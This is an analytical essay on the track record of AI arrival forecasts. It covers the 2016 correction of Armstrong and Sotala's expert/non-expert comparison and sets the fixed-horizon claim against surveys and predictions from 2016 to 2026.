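In the cleaned data, predicted waiting times hardly change over the decades, though they might be expected to if forecasters were learning from events. The correlation between the year of a prediction and its time to AI is 0.13, so the year accounts for less than 2% of the variation. AI Impacts also compared predictions from before 2000 with later ones. For any number of years after the prediction, the shares of the two groups expecting AI by then differed by at most about 15 percentage points.

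This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds. Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which leaves little time for change. The groups are also small, with 18 statements from before 2000 and 41 since, so the largest gap would have to be nearly 40 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The oldest predictions do look different. All six from before 1980 put AI closer than the whole dataset's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be 0.5 to the sixth power, or 1.6%. The probability of all six falling on the same side of the median, whether above or below, would be about 3%. Early sceptics may also be missing from the data because, as Armstrong had suggested, they tended to call AI impossible and so gave no date.

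A survey from the same period suggests that researchers then were not unusually optimistic. In 1972 Donald Michie asked more than sixty computer scientists working in or near AI when a machine would reach adult human intelligence. Fewer than a third expected it within 20 years, almost a third chose 50 years, and the rest thought it would take longer. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* ranks Michie's median of 50 years as the third longest among eleven surveys. He seems to have offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so anyone who expected it in 35 years had to round up or down. Even so, his survey is better evidence of what the field thought than the predictions of six people who chose to publish.

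Armstrong and Sotala found that the failed predictions were spread much like the whole collection, and inferred that recent forecasters were probably repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts also rejected this inference. To see the flaw in it, suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and that there is still no AI at the end of 2010.

| Year of prediction | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
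|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, failed |
| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, failed | 2020, still open |
| 2000 | 2010, failed | 2020, still open | 2030, still open |

Forecasters behaved identically in all three years, and their predictions split 1:1:1. The failed predictions split 3:2:1 because short-range predictions come due first.

For the failed predictions to match the full set, people making predictions in 2010 would have to behave very differently from earlier forecasters. With one prediction in each cell, there are three of each length so far. Reaching a 3:2:1 ratio would take at least six new 10-year predictions, three new 20-year predictions and no 30-year ones, for totals of nine, six and three. A match between failed predictions and all predictions is therefore a sign that recent forecasters give shorter times than their predecessors did. The distortion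 would be negligible if the groups had made their predictions a century apart, because the dates given in nearly all the older predictions would have passed. In the real data, however, the typical forecast length and the typical gap between forecasts are both around twenty years.

Evidence that new forecasts differ from old ones is mildly good news if the old ones were bad. But the direct comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 found little change, and it deserves more weight than a resemblance that Armstrong and Sotala judged by eye from 15 cases. AI Impacts accepted that the similarity between earlier and later predictions counts somewhat against current forecasts, because people who keep predicting the same wait may not be responding to events.

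They may also be reasoning well. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it has not already arrived, should always put the even-odds date 20 years ahead. That person would say 2010 in 1990 and 2030 in 2010, and would fit the fixed-horizon claim exactly without wanting to sound relevant or avoid embarrassment.

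## The 2016 correction and how the findings have fared since

On 17 May 2016, a year after AI Impacts published its cleaned data, Grace reported that the best-known result of the 2012 paper came from a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had compared two sets of predictions that differed in how the predictors reached their dates, instead of comparing experts with non-experts. Both sets contained experts and non-experts.

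### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala use the word "expert" in two ways. In their list of prediction methods, "expert authority" means that a prediction depends on an expert's judgement. Later, they say they also marked each prediction as "expert" or "non-expert" according to who made it. They counted people from fields such as AI research and software development as experts, and journalists, writers and amateurs as non-experts. The public spreadsheet has eight columns for methods but none that classifies the predictors.

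Grace concluded that the analysis had treated the "expert authority" column as a list of experts. That column marks 62 predictions and leaves 33 unmarked, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. This match is the strongest evidence, because an unrelated classification would be unlikely to divide the 95 predictions in the same way. No other column could have supplied the split, and Sotala, who had sorted the statements into categories, also thought the column must have been used this way.

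As Grace reads the label, it covers experts who consulted their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. The comparison was therefore between the two rows of this table, when it should have been between the two columns:

| | Made by an expert | Made by a non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| "Expert authority" (62) | Gives a date without further reasons | Relies on experts' opinions |
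| Everything else (33) | Gives a model or an argument | Relies on something other than experts |

The second row also contains restatements of earlier predictions and entries whose method was unclear.

Five people appear in both rows: Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Each has at least one prediction with the label and at least one without it, so each counts in the paper as both an expert and a non-expert. Their entries make up a little over 10% of the data. Other people seem to be misclassified. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on artificial general intelligence, were classified as non-experts. Brad Darrach, a journalist, was classified as an expert, presumably because he was passing on what AI researchers had told him.

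Grace found about ten obviously doubtful entries, though she had not checked everyone's background. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of real experts and 20% of real non-experts favour some range of dates, and that five people from each side, ten in all, end up in the wrong group. The 62 "experts" would then show about 38% and the 33 "non-experts" about 23%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, which someone looking at a graph might still notice. Ten errors therefore can't easily explain why the two published graphs looked almost identical, though they do weaken an already weak test.

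The comparison found that predictions resting on unexplained expert opinion have much the same dates as the rest, although this was not what Armstrong and Sotala were looking for. Grace doubted that this means much, because whether people mention their reasons on a given occasion is probably fairly random. Kurzweil, for example, gives about the same date whether or not he brings up computer hardware.

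### Armstrong's recount

AI Impacts did not redo the comparison with people correctly sorted into experts and non-experts. Grace thought this looked straightforward, but she had already delayed her post hoping to find time for it, and she wanted to stop people relying on the wrong result. She offered AI Impacts' four occupational groups as the best available substitute and thought the groups' predictions looked fairly different.

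Armstrong then made a new chart from those groups, and Grace added it to her post. The chart uses AI Impacts' minPY dates instead of his own median estimates. He called the data "incredibly sparse" and gave only percentages, so the numbers of people below are inferred from them.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Inferred count | Over 75 years ahead | Inferred count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 7 of 13 | 8% | 1 of 13 |
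| Other AI researchers | 27% | 6 of 22 | 23% | 5 of 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 7 of 15 | 20% | 3 of 15 |
| Others | 13% | 1 of 8 | 50% | 4 of 8 |
| All | 36% | 21 of 58 | 22% | 13 of 58 |

These counts reproduce both percentages for every group, and their totals reproduce his bottom row. They are also close to AI Impacts' group sizes, which are 13, 23, 14 and 9 when its early and late predictions are combined.

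Armstrong saw optimism among the AGI researchers and futurists and pessimism in the "other" group. He also thought that every group except "other" still clearly tended to predict dates 10 to 25 years away.

The groups are so small that a few different answers could change the differences between them a lot. The AGI researchers' share is twice that of the other AI researchers, but if three of the seven had named dates outside the window, the shares would have been 31% and 27%. If the two groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The figure for "others" comes from a single person.

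The comparison between experts and non-experts also depends on whether futurists count as experts. If only AGI and other AI researchers do, the shares in the window are 37% for experts and 35% for non-experts, which are closer together than the mistaken 34% and 39%. If futurists count as experts too, the shares are 40% and 13%. Either choice is defensible, because futurists think about AI dates for a living but mostly don't build AI.

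The recount also weakens the evidence that predictions cluster around a favourite date. In the 2012 count, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) fell in the ten-year band from 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong's new window is about 1.5 times as wide but still contains only 36%. The minPY date can be later than the one a person has in mind, so using it may explain part of the change, but the dates are less tightly bunched in this version.

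### What Armstrong and Sotala still defended

According to Grace, both men agreed that the finding was an error. Sotala explained on his blog that a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant had led to a flawed conclusion in the paper. He was embarrassed by the mistake but proud that they had published the data, because otherwise Grace could not have found the error.

Some readers took the correction to mean that AI experts might be good at predicting timelines after all. Sotala replied that this went too far, because three other lines of evidence still supported the paper's general conclusion: experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychologists have found that people rarely develop expertise at tasks like this.

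The psychological argument is the safest of these because it didn't rely on the dataset. The failed predictions are also real, but there were only 15, and only fairly short forecasts could have failed by 2012. The claim about disagreement needs some revision because the paper measured the spread of "expert" dates with the same misread column. Armstrong's recount can replace that measurement, with six of the 22 AI researchers putting AI 10 to 25 years away and five putting it more than 75 years away. They made their predictions in different decades, but that is still a lot of disagreement for one profession.

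None of this establishes that experts are no better than anyone else. Experts can be unreliable and still be the most reliable people available.

### A finding about surveys that came from public statements

Researchers have continued to repeat the fixed-horizon claim since the correction, sometimes in a stronger form than the original. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In an appendix on the history of the field, they credit "early expert surveys" with revealing a "persistent 15-to-25-year horizon bias", citing the 2014 paper by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh.

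That paper reports a peak at 15 to 25 years, but its data were mainly public statements, and the people who made them may not be typical of their field. It also repeats the mistaken expert split, so it is a poor source for a claim about experts.

Predicted waits were mostly longer in the early surveys, where most of the medians AI Impacts collected for 1972 to 2011 were between about 30 and 80 years. The clearest exception is Kruel's group of AGI researchers, whose median was about 20 years.

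Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and Sarma and colleagues say that each co-author then checked every reference. Such a check should catch an invented paper, but it can more easily miss a real paper that reports the cited number for a different kind of data.

### Forecasts since 2016

Sarma and colleagues also point out that a 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median forecast of 2047, which is within the two-decade window. They leave open whether progress in AI has ended the old pattern or only shifted it. The earlier surveys in the same series help answer this.

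AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at AI conferences when machines will be able to outperform humans at every task. The median predicted wait was about 45 years in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. If researchers always named the same number of years, these figures would be roughly equal. From 2016 to 2022 the wait fell by seven years while six years passed, so the predicted date stayed near 2060. The 2023 survey, the first since OpenAI released ChatGPT, put the date 13 years earlier. Its median falls inside the window, but because the wait had been shrinking, this is poor evidence that researchers prefer that distance.

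The choice of event matters at least as much as the year of the survey. In 2023 the same survey also asked about the full automation of labour, which requires people to deploy the machines as well as build them. The median answer was 2116, 93 years ahead. The same group's answers can therefore appear to fit the fixed-horizon claim or not fit it at all, depending on which question an analyst picks.

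Other forecasts have moved in the same direction. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median wait for AGI fell from 50 years in 2020 to under ten by 2025, although Sarma and colleagues note that the site's definition of AGI is less demanding than many others. Ajeya Cotra, who estimates dates from the computing power that training an AI might require, moved her median from about 2050 in 2020 to about 2040 in 2022, which cut the wait from about 30 years to about 18.

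The best recent evidence that forecasters tend to predict AGI about two decades ahead comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with very good records at predicting world events). It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, 24 and 21 years ahead.

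Those dates, however, are for when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming they agree before 2100. The median expert gave agreement by then an 80% chance. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional forecasts reach 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so they reach 62.5% in about 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers, but it puts the even-odds date around 31 years away, outside the window.

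Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AI much sooner, though they define it differently. Shane Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later, in an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

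Legg's record is a good counterexample to the fixed-horizon claim. At the end of 2011 he gave a distribution for human-level AGI with a mean of 2028, which was 17 years away and so within the popular band. He kept that date as the years passed, and Fortune (2025) reports that 2028 has been his median forecast for decades. One of Armstrong's readers had suspected in 2012 that forecasters might settle on calendar years rather than distances, as Legg has done. He may have been less consistent than he appears, though, because "minimal AGI" could be an easier target than what he had in mind in 2011.

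Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has moved his AGI forecast closer. In May he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he broadly expected AGI around 2030 and saw 2029 as possible. By October he expected it in two to three years, or roughly 2028 or 2029, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Kanchwala adds that news outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

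Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes testing for this by training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity. His definition is much closer to Legg's full AGI, which Legg estimates would arrive in about 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028. Their headline dates are almost the same, but Hassabis is several years more optimistic when similar definitions are compared.

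Both have named dates that will probably arrive while they are still working, so the usual explanation for a 20-year forecast, that it makes the work sound relevant without risking embarrassment, doesn't fit either of them. They may have other reasons to be optimistic, since they helped found a company trying to build AGI.

### Experts and the public on the same questions

The 2026 panel also allows a comparison that the 2012 spreadsheet could not, because the institute recruited experts, superforecasters and members of the public separately and asked them the same questions. In one question, it asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Experts did differ from the public here, but the superforecasters, who were not chosen for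 their knowledge of AI, expected the milestone soonest.

The groups barely differed on a nearer-term question, how long the longest such tasks would be at the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, compared with an actual level of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress the experts expected by the end of the year had appeared within three weeks.

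Similar underestimates have been common. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly overestimated it slightly. This is some evidence that knowing about AI improves forecasts, at least over short periods. It also shows that the old record of overoptimism is a poor guide to which way the next forecasts will be wrong.

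Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, organised forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, and the results fit Shanteau's argument about feedback. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the AI experts had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters were still guessing too low. Benchmark forecasts can be checked within a year or so, which lets forecasters learn from their mistakes.
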